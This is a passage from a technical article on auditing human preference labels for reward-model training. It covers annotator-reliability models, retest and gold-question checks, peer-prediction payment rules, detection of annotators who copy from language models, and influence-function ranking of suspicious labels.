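where γ_i(t) is the probability that t is the true answer to pair i. The reliability step is

C_j(t, k) = (sum of γ_i(t) over the pairs to which j answered k) / (sum of γ_i(t) over all pairs j answered),

and π_t becomes the average of γ_i(t) over the dataset. Every round makes the recorded answers at least as probable under the model as before, but the process can stop at a solution that is only locally best. The confusion matrix captures habits that a single accuracy figure would hide, such as calling everything a tie to avoid a decision.

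In effect, each vote counts in proportion to the logarithm of the annotator's odds of being right, so one annotator with 87% accuracy outweighs four with 60%. Even an annotator who is always wrong becomes useful, because a model that has learned this can reverse his answers and recover every label, whereas a majority vote that includes him errs 24% of the time.

The model makes demanding assumptions. It requires annotators to behave the same way throughout and to make errors that are independent once the true label is fixed (*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, 2021). *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this "a simplified version of reality" that has nonetheless proved very useful. The 80/20 mixture of easy and hard pairs violates the independence assumption, because an error by one annotator is a sign that the pair is hard and that the next annotator may err too.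 Huang and colleagues say their reliability scores do not unfairly penalise annotators who happened to get ambiguous pairs, but this can be only partly true because their model has no term for difficulty.

GLAD, an extension described in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), adds a term for how easy each item is. The probability that annotator m labels item i correctly becomes 1/(1 + e^(−αβ)), where α is the annotator's ability and β is the item's easiness. When β is near zero, even the best annotator is guessing, so an error there barely lowers their estimated ability. This helps with hard pairs but not much with padded answers that most people wrongly like, because the most obvious explanation for a clear majority is that the majority is right.

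More data cannot settle whether the inferred labels are correct or all reversed, because the recorded answers are equally probable if every true label is reversed and every honest annotator is treated as a liar. The method avoids the reversed solution only because it starts from the majority vote, which is reasonable as long as most annotators are honest.

### Asking the same person twice

The content analyst Klaus Krippendorff distinguished three kinds of reliability, which *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) summarises as stability, reproducibility and accuracy. Comparing annotators with each other measures reproducibility. To measure stability, the auditor runs a test-retest check, showing the same pair to the same person again later.

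Hardly anyone measures test-retest reliability, which is how consistently an annotator labels the same item on different occasions. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language technology, reported it. Very few of the practitioners interviewed for the paper had measured it, although one called it "low-hanging fruit".

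Checking annotators against themselves uses the same arithmetic as comparing them with peers. An honest annotator who errs independently on 13% of readings gives the same answer twice 77% of the time, compared with 50% for a random one. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 others in between so that people don't remember their answer, and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. Flagging anyone who changes eight or more of 20 repeated answers catches 87% of random answerers and wrongly flags 6% of honest annotators. They estimate that 500 repeats in a 10,000-label project add $250 to a $5,000 bill. With five annotators labeling 2,000 items each, that gives 100 repeats per person, which is more than enough. But an annotator with only 150 labels would have to repeat 13% of them to reach 20.

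The right alarm level depends on how often honest annotators change their answers, which may be more often than the 13% error rate implies. The 68% self-agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* corresponds to a 20% error rate on each reading. If that is normal, an alarm at eight changes in 20 would wrongly flag 29% of honest annotators. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* cites Krippendorff's warning that retests can also make annotators careless and lower their standards as they tire.

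Annotators can be consistent with themselves but disagree with one another, or the reverse. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they rated a pair again after a long delay, with the order reversed, every rating was within one point of the original. Yet alpha between annotators was 0.61 for similarity of form and only 0.33 for similarity of meaning, so their opinions were stable but differed from one another's.

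In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored 250 texts a second time. Their new scores correlated with each other at 0.68, but with their own earlier scores at only 0.58 and 0.42. Careless annotators would not have agreed with each other this closely. Both had probably changed how they understood the scale since the first round, so a retest alone would have made their improvement look like carelessness.

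### Inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues make the broadest claim about self-contradiction in alignment data. They examined two public datasets. PRISM contains people's scores, from 1 to 100, for responses in conversations with language models. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) built PluriHarms to study disagreement, and it contains ratings from 100 people who each scored the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Neither dataset has people choose between two responses, so a changed score does not necessarily mean a changed preference.

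The position paper defines an inconsistency as a gap of at least 15 points between one annotator's scores for two similar items. It measures similarity by converting prompts into numerical vectors and comparing their directions, with a cutoff of 0.9 for PRISM and 0.7 for PluriHarms, where no prompt appears twice. It finds that 55% of similar pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms are inconsistent. The PRISM figure probably overstates the problem, because the paper compares prompts, and different responses to the same prompt may deserve different scores.

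A stricter search of PRISM found 44 cases in which the same person gave identical responses from the same model scores at least 15 points apart. In 25 of them, Ghafouri and colleagues could see no plausible basis for any preference. One annotator scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In another 14, the annotator had probably weighed competing considerations differently each time. For example, a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and then 54. Four cases looked like confusion about the task, and one looked like a real but unsettled view. Because all 44 were selected for being inconsistent, they can't be used to estimate how often people contradict themselves.

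PluriHarms gives a better idea of how consistent annotators are with themselves. It has three pairs of prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues treated as the same request in different words, and 17% of the ratings on those pairs differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a near-identical request about manipulating boron levels. However, the sample is narrow, and a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.

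According to the paper's abstract, filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm classification for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by 13.2 points. These figures attract the most attention, but the details behind them are less dramatic.

Here the paper uses a different measure, the inconsistency ratio. Prompts fall into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and each annotator gets a ratio for each theme with at least five prompts. The ratio is the variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme, divided by the variance expected in the same number of their ratings chosen at random. Ghafouri and colleagues then split the annotators at the median ratio, so filtering removes about half of them, or roughly 50 people. They repeatedly drew five of the remaining annotators, called a prompt harmful if the majority rated it above 50, and compared the results with those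 from the full pool.

Using only the more consistent half of the annotators flipped the label for 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11.3%, and using only the less consistent half flipped 11. Together these make 28, or 18.7%, which is presumably the source of the headline figure. Only the 11.3% reflects the removal of inconsistent annotators, and some of those flips might have occurred after removing a random half, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose mostly borderline prompts.

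The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts as more harmful, by 13.2 points on average. Dropping the less consistent half would shift the overall mean by about half that, 6.6 points.

Unlike a retest, the ratio can be higher without an annotator contradicting themselves. An annotator who gives every prompt about child harm a score near 100 gets a low ratio, while one who scores a mild question lower than a dangerous request gets a higher ratio. This may partly explain why the ratio correlates so strongly with leniency (r = −0.65 with the mean harm rating). The result still shows that removing half the annotators by a seemingly neutral statistic can make the data stricter.

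Annotators are also probably not the right thing to remove. Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in the ratio, which varied more between themes than between people. The distribution had no separate cluster of bad annotators.

### Annotators whom the checks misjudge

Comparing how often annotators disagree with one another and with themselves shows which annotators an auditor can tell apart. The table is based on an assumed error rate of 13% for every annotator who is trying.

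| Annotator | Disagrees with honest majority annotators | Disagrees with own earlier answer |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, shares the majority's views | 23% | 23% |
| Answers at random | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the longer response | 39% | 0% |
| Always picks the wrong response | 87% | 0% |
| Honest, sees 30% of pairs differently | 39% | 23% |

Comparing annotators with their peers can't distinguish someone who always picks the longer response from a thoughtful person with different values. Having them label the same pairs again separates them, but only because the annotator who picks by length does so with suspiciously perfect consistency. An auditor who rewards only self-consistency will rank that annotator highest, along with anyone who lies consistently.

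Suppose a fifth of the annotators hold stable values that lead them to the opposite answer on 30% of pairs. They would disagree with a random colleague on 36% of pairs, and the earlier rule (19 disagreements in 50) would flag about 43% of them, compared with 4% of the majority. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, simulated this situation with 150 annotators, 20% of them in the minority, and five answers for each of 500 items. As the share of divisive items rose, majority voting, Dawid-Skene, MACE and two related models all recovered the minority's labels less well. Their model, NUTMEG, allows a separate true label for each group and recovered most of the minority's labels with little loss for the majority. Its estimates of annotator competence also correlated better with the true values (0.81, compared with 0.58 for MACE). But it requires each annotator's group as an input and assumes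 that everyone within a group agrees.

An annotator who reads "helpful" differently from the developer produces the same numbers as one with a minority preference. They will pass every retest, because their answers reflect a real preference about the wrong thing. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing annotators about how they read the criteria, or looking for items that otherwise similar groups answer differently. Once the developer has clarified the instruction, they need to have the existing labels redone. Removing the annotator instead would leave the instruction ambiguous for the next one.

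Collusion undermines comparisons between annotators. If two of the three annotators on every pair copy from each other, Dawid-Skene will estimate their accuracy at 100% and the honest third annotator's at 77%. Such copying is easy to detect by checking for excessive agreement, since two independent annotators with 13% error rates would match on 50 pairs in a row only about three times in a million. This check would miss a ring that answers honestly except on a few chosen pairs. Random assignment is the better defence. If five of 100 annotators collude and each pair goes to three people at random, only 0.6% of pairs will go to two or more colluders. Letting annotators choose their own work removes this protection.

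In many datasets each pair has only one label, so annotators can't be compared on the same pair. The auditor can instead compare an annotator's labels with those on similar pairs, or pay for second labels on some pairs. With 100 annotators, 2,500 second labels are enough to give everyone 50 comparisons, because each one provides a comparison for two people. In a set of 15,000 pairs, this would expose annotators who answer at random, at a sixth of the cost of a second label for every pair. It would not identify good annotators' occasional mistakes on the other 12,500 pairs. If the release omits annotator identities, the auditor can't link the results of peer comparison or retesting to a person.

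### Is disagreement error or information?

Whether an auditor should remove disagreement depends on its cause. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls disagreement noise when it comes from inattention, unclear guidelines or mistakes, and signal when the task requires people to draw on their own beliefs and experience. Most preference datasets contain both kinds of disagreement.

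The argument for treating disagreement between annotators as error is partly that a language model has to give some answer, and a training label has to indicate a preference. Some dissent is plainly worthless, like the three scores for "Hello", and keeping every dissenting label means keeping the spammers' labels too. Huang and colleagues assume a hidden true preference for each pair, which they describe as a statistical summary and not as an objectively correct answer. They report that inferring this preference and giving contested pairs less weight trains better models than standard methods do. However they describe the summary, though, their calculation still lowers the reliability score of any annotator who departs from it.

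One argument for treating disagreement as information is that much of it has a sensible explanation. *Diverging Preferences* found that annotators diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In a hand-coded sample of these disagreements, differing tastes in length played a part in 38% of those from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2, while errors in the responses played a part in only 14% and 24%. The models had made these errors, and annotators had missed them or weighed them differently. Reward models trained on majority labels nonetheless predicted about as clear a winner on contested pairs as on unanimous ones.

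Under the Bradley-Terry formula, majority voting improves preference data when annotators disagree by mistake but distorts it when they disagree sincerely. Suppose 60% of careful people prefer response y. Training on everyone's labels gives a score gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.4 points, which accurately reflects the mild majority. If the developer first takes the majority vote of a large panel, every label favours y and training keeps widening the gap. Now suppose y is simply better and 13% of annotators choose the other response by mistake. Individual labels give a gap of 1.9 points, and majority votes of three give 3.0, which is closer to the truth.

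Some models preserve more of the differences between annotators. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes giving each annotator a parameter β that multiplies the score gap, so a careful annotator has a high β and one who answers at random has a β of zero. But this still assumes that all annotators judge by the same scores, with varying reliability, so no value of β describes someone who consistently prefers something else.

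An auditor also can't expect demographic data to separate sincere dissenters from careless annotators. In PluriHarms, annotators' traits explained 2.3% of the variance in harm ratings on their own and 6.9% with interactions between traits included, while features of the prompts explained 27%. The traits matter, as Li and colleagues argue, but they leave most individual differences unexplained.

When a response contains a checkable mistake, an expert can settle the disagreement, and a label that disagrees with the expert is an error. When the choice is about length, tone or whether to refuse, it is safer to keep the individual labels and look only for annotators who contradict themselves or follow a mechanical rule. Fleisig and colleagues' results suggest removing very few annotators based on labelling behaviour alone. In both of their datasets, every filter they tested eventually moved the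 average label away from the honest annotators' average, and they recommend removing fewer than 5% of annotators.

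## Testing annotators with questions whose answers are known

Comparing annotators with one another is unreliable when most of them share a mistake, because the one who disagrees may be right. Gold questions avoid this problem by comparing each annotator's answers with answers the auditor already trusts. A poor score is a reason to doubt all of an annotator's labels, but it doesn't show which ones are wrong.

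### Twenty questions and a pass mark

Let every annotator answer 20 gold questions, and let the auditor investigate anyone who gets six or more wrong. If an annotator errs on each question independently with probability e, the chance of failing is

P(six or more wrong) = Σ C(20, k) e^k (1 − e)^(20−k), summed over k from 6 to 20,

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of 20.

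| Annotator | Error rate | Chance of failing |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 13% | 3.7% |
| Honest, but flips 5% of labels at random | 16.7% | 10% |
| Always picks the longer response | 35% | 75% |
| Answers at random | 50% | 98% |

The test is very good at detecting annotators who don't read the responses but poor at detecting those who skip only some of them. Flipping 5% of labels at random raises the error rate only from 13% to 16.7%, because some flips correct honest mistakes. To detect that rise with 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, an auditor would need about 550 gold questions per annotator, more than three times the 150 pairs an annotator might be hired to label.

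A stricter pass mark catches more random answerers but also flags more honest annotators. If five wrong answers are enough to fail, the test catches 99% of random answerers and flags 11% of honest annotators. With seven, it catches 94% and flags 1%. At the original mark of six, if five of 100 annotators answer at random, the auditor can expect to flag all five and three or four honest people. If only one annotator answers at random, most of those flagged will be honest, so a failed test is a reason to investigate before discarding anyone's work.

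Gold questions require fewer expert verdicts because the auditor can reuse them across annotators. Giving 100 annotators the same 35 gold questions has the same power to detect a bad annotator as having an expert judge 35 labels from each. This takes 35 expert verdicts instead of 3,500, but it also requires 3,500 crowd answers. Having an expert judge 3,500 labels would also correct several hundred wrong ones, which gold questions don't do.

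Clearer gold questions further reduce the number needed. If honest annotators err on only 5% of them, a ten-question test that flags anyone with three or more wrong answers catches 95% of random answerers and flags 1% of honest annotators. These rates are about the same as for a test of 20 harder questions that flags anyone with seven or more wrong. But very easy questions won't reveal an annotator who reads everything but misses subtle errors.

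### When the annotator knows about the test

The error rates in the table are fixed, but annotators who know the rules can choose how hard to work. An annotator who clicks at random on a tenth of pairs has an error rate of 16.7%, the same as the annotator who flips 5%, and fails 10% of the time instead of 3.7%. If passing earns a bonus worth half the base payment, skipping a tenth of the reading reduces expected pay by only about 2%.

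In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) analyse this problem with a principal-agent model, which economists use when an employer can't observe how hard someone works. The annotator chooses a level of commitment θ between 0 and 1. In one version, θ is the probability of judging a pair properly instead of guessing. The company can't see θ, so it estimates θ from the annotator's answers to n gold questions and pays a bonus W if the estimate reaches a threshold τ. The annotator weighs the value of the money against the effort, and the company takes this into account when it sets the payment rule.

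Their simplest case, in which gold answers produce normally distributed scores with variance 1, shows how strategic behaviour changes the test. Let x = √n(θ − τ) be the annotator's safety margin in standard errors, φ the standard normal density and E′(θ) the cost of a little more commitment. A small increase in θ raises the chance of a bonus by √n φ(x) per unit, so the annotator stops trying harder when

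W √n φ(x) = E′(θ).

This means that φ(x) is proportional to 1/√n. Since φ(x) falls like e^(−x²/2), the margin x grows only like √(log n). The chance of failing is roughly φ(x)/x, which makes it of order

1/√(n log n).

For an annotator who doesn't adjust, the chance of failing would shrink exponentially as questions are added. An honest annotator with a 13% error rate would fail 3.7% of the time with 20 questions and a limit of six wrong, but less than 0.01% of the time with 80 questions and a limit of 24. For a strategic annotator, the same fourfold increase cuts the failure rate by a factor of only about 2.4, because the annotator responds to the more precise test by working closer to the threshold.

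Liu and colleagues prove that this rate holds for a broad family of distributions and that no pass-or-fail bonus that induces the desired commitment can beat it in the worst case. The company's loss from being unable to observe effort shrinks at the same slow rate, because risk-averse annotators want compensation for the chance of missing the bonus. Paying a little for each correct gold answer shrinks the loss faster, at a rate of 1/n, but gives the company less control over how much effort annotators choose. The model also leaves out sabotage, since an annotator with θ = 0 guesses and nobody prefers to be wrong.

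### Choosing the questions

The model implies two criteria for gold questions. Their answers should be certain, because a wrong answer to a question that splits careful people evenly doesn't show how much effort the annotator made. Gold questions should also have the same format as ordinary pairs, or annotators will recognise them and work hard only on them.

To find suitable pairs cheaply, Liu and colleagues score the unlabelled data with an existing reward model and keep the pairs on which it is most certain. Its certainty is 2|p − 1/2|, where p is the probability it gives that the first response is better. On most of six public preference datasets, the model's choice matched the recorded label for more than 90% of the tenth of pairs it was most certain about. They suggest having experts then filter the candidates, which matters because the chance of failing an honest annotator rises from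 3.7% to 17% if two of the 20 "known" answers are wrong.

The two criteria also conflict, because the most certain pairs are unusually easy and so are not typical of the ordinary work. If the reward model is confident mainly when the better response is also the longer one, an annotator who always picks the longer response will pass. The auditor should include enough pairs in which the shorter response is clearly better.

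Liu and colleagues tested their selection method by hiring 90 annotators on Prolific, a platform for recruiting research participants, to choose the safer response in nine pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset. Seven were ordinary pairs with fairly clear answers. The other two were gold questions, and annotators earned a bonus for getting both right. Half the annotators saw ordinary-looking gold questions that the reward model had selected. The other half saw the same two pairs with an added sentence telling them which response to choose, as survey attention checks do.

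| Type of gold question | Accuracy on ordinary pairs, passed both | Accuracy on ordinary pairs, failed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The ordinary-looking questions separated good annotators from bad ones by about four points more than the instructed checks did, but the experiment is too small to establish the difference, since each half produced only 315 answers to ordinary pairs. Even if equal numbers of annotators had passed and failed, the standard error of the difference would be about five points. One of the instructed checks also told annotators to pick a response that was plainly less safe, so someone who followed the general instructions would have failed it. Two questions are also a weak test, because an annotator who guesses passes both a quarter of the time.

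The experiment also can't show whether gold questions made anyone work harder, because every annotator was offered the bonus and everyone had gold questions.

### Paying annotators for agreement

Spot checking lets an auditor test annotators without preparing gold questions. After an annotator submits labels, the auditor gets expert verdicts on a random share of them and bases pay on how well the labels match the verdicts. The annotator can't tell which pairs will be checked, because the auditor hasn't chosen them yet. But each annotator's labels need their own expert verdicts, so the cost grows with the number of annotators.

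Peer prediction replaces the expert with other annotators. The simplest version pays two people whenever they give the same answer to the same pair, which they can exploit by always clicking left. Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed a better rule in 2013, which pays a bonus when two annotators' answers to the same item match and deducts a penalty when their answers to different items match. If the bonus and penalty are both 1, annotators who always click left earn 1 − 1 = 0. Honest annotators with 13% error rates agree on 77% of shared pairs and 50% of unrelated ones, so they earn an average of 0.27.

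This rule assumes that all tasks look alike before anyone has judged them. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, point out that comparisons don't fit this assumption, because someone who prefers response A to B and B to C will probably prefer A to C. Their version uses that structure. If one annotator prefers A to B, then B is probably poor and A is probably good, so a third response C is more likely to beat B than to beat A. The first annotator therefore earns a bonus when a second person prefers C to B, and pays a penalty when another prefers C to A. (If the first annotator prefers B, the signs reverse.)

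Chen and colleagues prove that an annotator earns the most by reporting honestly if everyone else does, and that no other strategy shared by all annotators pays more. Each person needs to judge only one pair, but the developer needs comparisons among at least three responses to the same prompt. Datasets with only two responses per prompt would need extra responses and labels.

### Does peer prediction save expert verdicts?

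It seems natural to combine the two methods, using spot checks for some labels and peer prediction for the rest. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, argue that this can require more expert verdicts than spot checking alone. Their argument was about students grading one another's essays, but its premises carry over to preference data:

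1. Annotators can judge an item properly, which takes effort, or use some feature that everyone can see at a glance. For essays this might be formatting, and for preference pairs it might be which response is longer.
2. The payment rule doesn't know in advance how honest answers are distributed. It therefore can't tell agreement about quality from agreement about length.
3. Annotators who all use the cheap feature agree at least as often as honest ones and save the effort, so they can all be better off than if everyone were honest.
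4. Expert verdicts favour honest work. An annotator who knew that a label would be checked would choose to make the effort.

Gao and colleagues prove from the first two premises that no such payment rule based only on annotators' reports can guarantee that honesty is the best outcome for all of them. If annotators dislike effort, there are always situations in which they would all prefer the low-effort feature.

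The remaining premises lead to the comparison with spot checking. Under plain spot checking, the company pays a fixed amount for unchecked labels, so annotators can ignore what others do. If effort costs c per pair and the average reward on a checked pair is y_h for honest work and y_l for the cheap feature, honesty pays when the share of labels checked is at least

p = c / (y_h − y_l).

An honest annotator matches the expert 87% of the time, and one who always picks the longer response matches 65% of the time, a difference of 0.22. If the reward for a match is 1 and the effort cost of honest annotation is 0.05, the company must check at least 0.05/0.22, or 23%, of labels to make honest work worthwhile.

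Suppose the company pays for unchecked labels with the bonus-and-penalty rule. With the two sides shuffled, annotators who all pick the longer response agree on every shared pair and on half of unrelated ones, so they earn 0.5 per pair, compared with 0.27 for honest annotators. Spot checks must make up for this difference as well as for the effort of honest labeling, so the company must check at least 62% of labels before everyone is better off when all are honest. Eliminating this strategy altogether would require checking 72%, because a lone honest annotator among people who judge by length loses most of the agreement payment.

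Gao and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, the same ordering holds for every suitable peer-prediction rule they knew of. Their result concerns what annotators could gain by coordinating, not how often they do so. Annotators reported truthfully in some of the experiments they cite but colluded on uninformative answers in another.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, respond by measuring how much spot checking a peer-prediction rule is worth. A rule has a spot check equivalence of 50% if it motivates effort as cheaply as comparing half of all labels with the truth. They simulated 50 workers who each labelled 50 of 500 items, using error rates from a real crowdsourcing dataset. At a moderate effort level, several peer-prediction rules scored slightly below 50% and two simpler ones above 60%. In a dataset of 15,000 labels, such rules would be worth thousands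 of expert verdicts. The rules did much worse when everyone made little effort, since comparing an annotator with careless peers reveals little.

Xu and colleagues trace the disagreement with the 2016 result to three assumptions. Gao and colleagues add up payments item by item, whereas the simulation pays workers by rank, which can motivate effort more cheaply. The earlier model also fixes the reward for a checked label, although a company could check fewer labels and pay more for each match. Finally, it assumes that workers who make no effort all see the same signal, and that using this signal pays better than honesty when effort is free. Xu and colleagues argue that this amounts to assuming that peer prediction has a spot check equivalence of zero.

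The objection about fixed rewards matters less than it seems. If the reward for matching the expert rises from 1 to 10 in the example, plain spot checking needs to cover only 2.3% of labels, but the combination still needs at least 11%. The result depends on whether workers can coordinate on a low-effort signal such as length. In the simulation, nobody can gain by doing so, because workers who make no effort choose answers independently at random and everyone reports what they see. Xu and colleagues accept that low-effort signals could still be grounds for a very strong critique, and give the example of annotators who reward responses for sounding authoritative instead of being true. Preference data has several such signals, so the 2016 argument fits it better than the simulation does.

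More recent work hasn't removed the problem. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (2026) proposes paying annotators for agreement between whole rankings, but its strongest guarantee holds only if they cannot coordinate on an external indexing of the items.

Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown (2019), in *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems*, prove that fewer trusted grades are needed if the chance of a check depends on the answer. In their model, checked answers earn a reward for matching and unchecked ones earn nothing, so annotators can be paid only when they are checked. In the example above, the company would check 19% of the labels that favour the shorter response and 10% of those that favour the longer one. An annotator who always picks the longer response would then have fewer chances to be paid. The average rate of checking falls from 23% to 14%. If several people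 label the same pair, the company should sometimes use an available expert verdict to check only some of them, because checking everyone increases the total number of verdicts needed.

### Annotators who copy from a language model

Annotators can also agree with little effort by using a language model. Veselovsky and colleagues reported in 2023 that as many as 40% of MTurk workers had used one to cheat on a summarisation task. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites this figure and notes that most detection methods need written text, whereas a preference label is a single click.

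Gold questions are unlikely to expose annotators who copy their answers from a language model. A pair with a clear answer is easy for a language model too, particularly if a reward model was used to select pairs with clear answers. Ordinary peer prediction may even reward copying, since two annotators who consult the same model will usually agree.

In Zhang and colleagues' method, the company asks a language model to answer the items, then compares annotators only within groups of items that the model answered the same way. Within each group, the payment is again the rate of agreement on the same item minus the rate of agreement on different items. If the model chose left on every pair in a group, annotators who copy it also choose left every time and earn 1 − 1 = 0. Honest annotators still agree more often on the same pair than on different pairs, because they notice when the model is wrong.

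The advantage shrinks as models improve. Honest annotators with independent 13% error rates earn an average of 0.18 if the model is right 80% of the time, but only 0.05 if it is right 95% of the time. Separating them from copiers then takes many more shared pairs.

Zhang and colleagues tested their assumptions on two datasets of subjective labels with five language models. When the company and the cheaters used the same model, people's answers were more strongly correlated with one another than the model's answers were, after allowing for the company's copy. This difference was enough to detect simulated cheaters who copied or guessed on some items and worked honestly on the rest. The method was also the most robust of those tested on mixed crowds. It may miss someone who reads each pair before deciding whether to follow the model. Catching such a person could require substantial checking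 against known answers.

The same approach should help with length, although they did not test this. The company can record which response is longer and compare annotators only within groups of response pairs where the longer response is on the same side. Annotators who always pick the longer response then earn nothing and honest ones earn about 0.25, which reverses the order in the earlier example. The company can do this only for easily observed signals it has thought to measure.

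### Leaked questions and contested topics

Reusing gold questions saves money but makes them easier to identify. If each ordinary pair goes to only one annotator, any pair that two annotators have both seen must be a gold question. Two annotators who compare their pairs can find all 20 and then answer the rest at random. Liu and colleagues cite work by Checco and colleagues that describes this sort of attack, and recommend using a few tens to a hundred gold questions so that annotators can't easily learn them all.

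Gold questions are harder for colluding annotators to identify when the pool is larger. If each annotator gets 20 questions at random from a pool of 200, two annotators will share about two of them, though a ring of ten could still identify about a quarter of the pool by looking for repeats. Ordinary pairs sent to more than one annotator serve as decoys, and their second labels can also be used for peer comparison. An annotator who does perfectly on gold questions but disagrees with peers on half of the ordinary pairs has probably seen the answers.

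More questions cost more to write and check. According to Liu and colleagues, Oleson and colleagues reduce this work by automatically altering items with known answers to create new gold questions, while people audit the types of alteration. In preference data, this could mean inserting a factual error into one of two similar responses. Zarkoob and colleagues describe another method, by Goel and Faltings, which gives gold questions to a small group of annotators and uses that group's answers on other items to assess everyone else. This method needs fewer gold questions but assumes that people behave the same way on every task.

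Auditors cannot write questions with certain answers where careful people disagree. Liu and colleagues give two examples of pairs without a clear winner: two histories of the bed, and two lists of tips for attending a seminar. Political and moral questions are harder still, because an auditor who chooses a "correct" response imposes their own view. If the gold questions reflect the majority's view on a typical mix of pairs, an honest annotator who disagrees with the majority on 30% of them fails the 20-question test about three-quarters of the time.

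Restricting the gold questions to checkable facts brings the failure rate back to 3.7%, but doesn't test annotators on contested topics. An annotator who answers arithmetic and geography questions honestly but flips every label about one politician will pass.

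## Inspecting the labels with the largest influence

An influence score estimates how much each label raises or lowers the model's loss on a trusted validation set. An expert then checks the labels estimated to raise it most. Unlike gold questions, which identify annotators to doubt, this method ranks individual labels, so it works even when each pair has only one label and the released data omits annotator identities.

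### The influence formula

The direct way to measure a pair's effect is to train the model with and without it, but a set of 15,000 pairs would then need 15,000 extra training runs. Influence functions, which come from the statistics of the 1970s, replace the retraining with calculus. Suppose that pair i gets slightly more weight in training. The influence score is the rate at which the validation loss then changes. For a reward model with parameters θ, Min and colleagues write it as

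I(i) = −∇L_val(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_i(θ).

The formula is easiest to read from the right:

- ∇ℓ_i is the gradient of the pair's own loss, a list of slopes with one entry per parameter. Training on the pair pushes the parameters in the opposite direction.
- H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It measures how firmly the whole dataset holds each parameter in place. Its inverse converts a push into a movement, and loosely held parameters move further.
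- ∇L_val is the gradient of the validation loss, which converts the movement of the parameters into a change in that loss.

The minus sign is there because training moves against the gradient. A positive score means more weight on the pair would raise the validation loss, so the labels with the highest positive scores are the most suspicious. Some work uses the opposite sign, so an auditor should check the convention before sorting. In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), for example, a higher score means a more beneficial pair.

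To illustrate the calculation, suppose a reward model with two parameters scores each response as a × relevance + b × length and trains on 100 pairs. In 80 pairs, the responses are equally long but one is more relevant by one unit, and annotators chose the more relevant one 60 times. In the other 20 pairs, the responses are equally relevant but one has a unit of padding, and annotators chose the padded one 15 times. An expert would reverse 35 labels in all, the 20 that favor the less relevant response and the 15 that favor the padded one.

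Training sets both a and b to ln 3, or 1.10, because the model then gives the majority label in each group a probability of 75%, which matches the data. The Hessian entry for a is 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.15, and the entry for b is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.0375. The entries linking a and b are zero because no pair differs in both respects, so each entry can be inverted separately, giving 6.7 for a and 26.7 for b.

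The validation set is a single pair in which the better response is one unit more relevant and one unit shorter. The model scores the two responses equally, so the validation gradient is (−0.5, +0.5), and raising a or lowering b would reduce the loss.

| Label favours | Labels | Correct? | Loss | Gradient (a, b) | Influence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More relevant response | 60 | Yes | 0.29 | (−0.25, 0) | −0.8 |
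| Less relevant response | 20 | No | 1.39 | (0.75, 0) | +2.5 |
| Padded response | 15 | No | 0.29 | (0, −0.25) | +3.3 |
| Shorter response | 5 | Yes | 1.39 | (0, 0.75) | −10 |

The score for a label that favours the padded response is −(0.5 × 26.7 × −0.25), or +3.3. Dividing this by the 100 training pairs gives 0.033, the predicted drop in validation loss from deleting one such label. Retraining on the other 99 pairs lowers the loss by 0.034.

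### High influence, high loss, rarity and error

A high loss means only that the trained model gives the label a low probability. In the example, the five correct labels that favour the shorter response have a loss of 1.39, the same as the 20 labels that favour the less relevant response, so ranking by loss would not separate the two groups. It would also put the 15 labels for padded responses at the bottom, because the model has learned the annotators' bias and predicts these labels. The influence score identifies those 15 because the validation pair contradicts the bias.

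Labels on rarer kinds of pairs get larger influence scores, whether positive or negative. Only a fifth of the pairs differ in length, so the same push moves b four times as far as it moves a. The five correct labels have the score furthest from zero, and they counteract the bias more than any others. An auditor who sorted by absolute size would waste the first five verdicts on them.

A positive score doesn't prove that a label is wrong either. When training reaches the minimum of its loss, the gradients of all the training pairs sum to zero, and so do the scores. In the example, 15 scores of +3.3 offset five of −10. Even a dataset with no errors will therefore usually contain many positive scores, so zero can't serve as the threshold for flagging labels. Only expert verdicts can show how far down the ranking the errors extend.

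### Making the calculation affordable

Min and colleagues built their reward model on Llama-3-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters. The model's Hessian would have about 8 billion rows and as many columns. They cut the number of trainable parameters to 42 million with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. The Hessian for those parameters is still far too large to store or invert.

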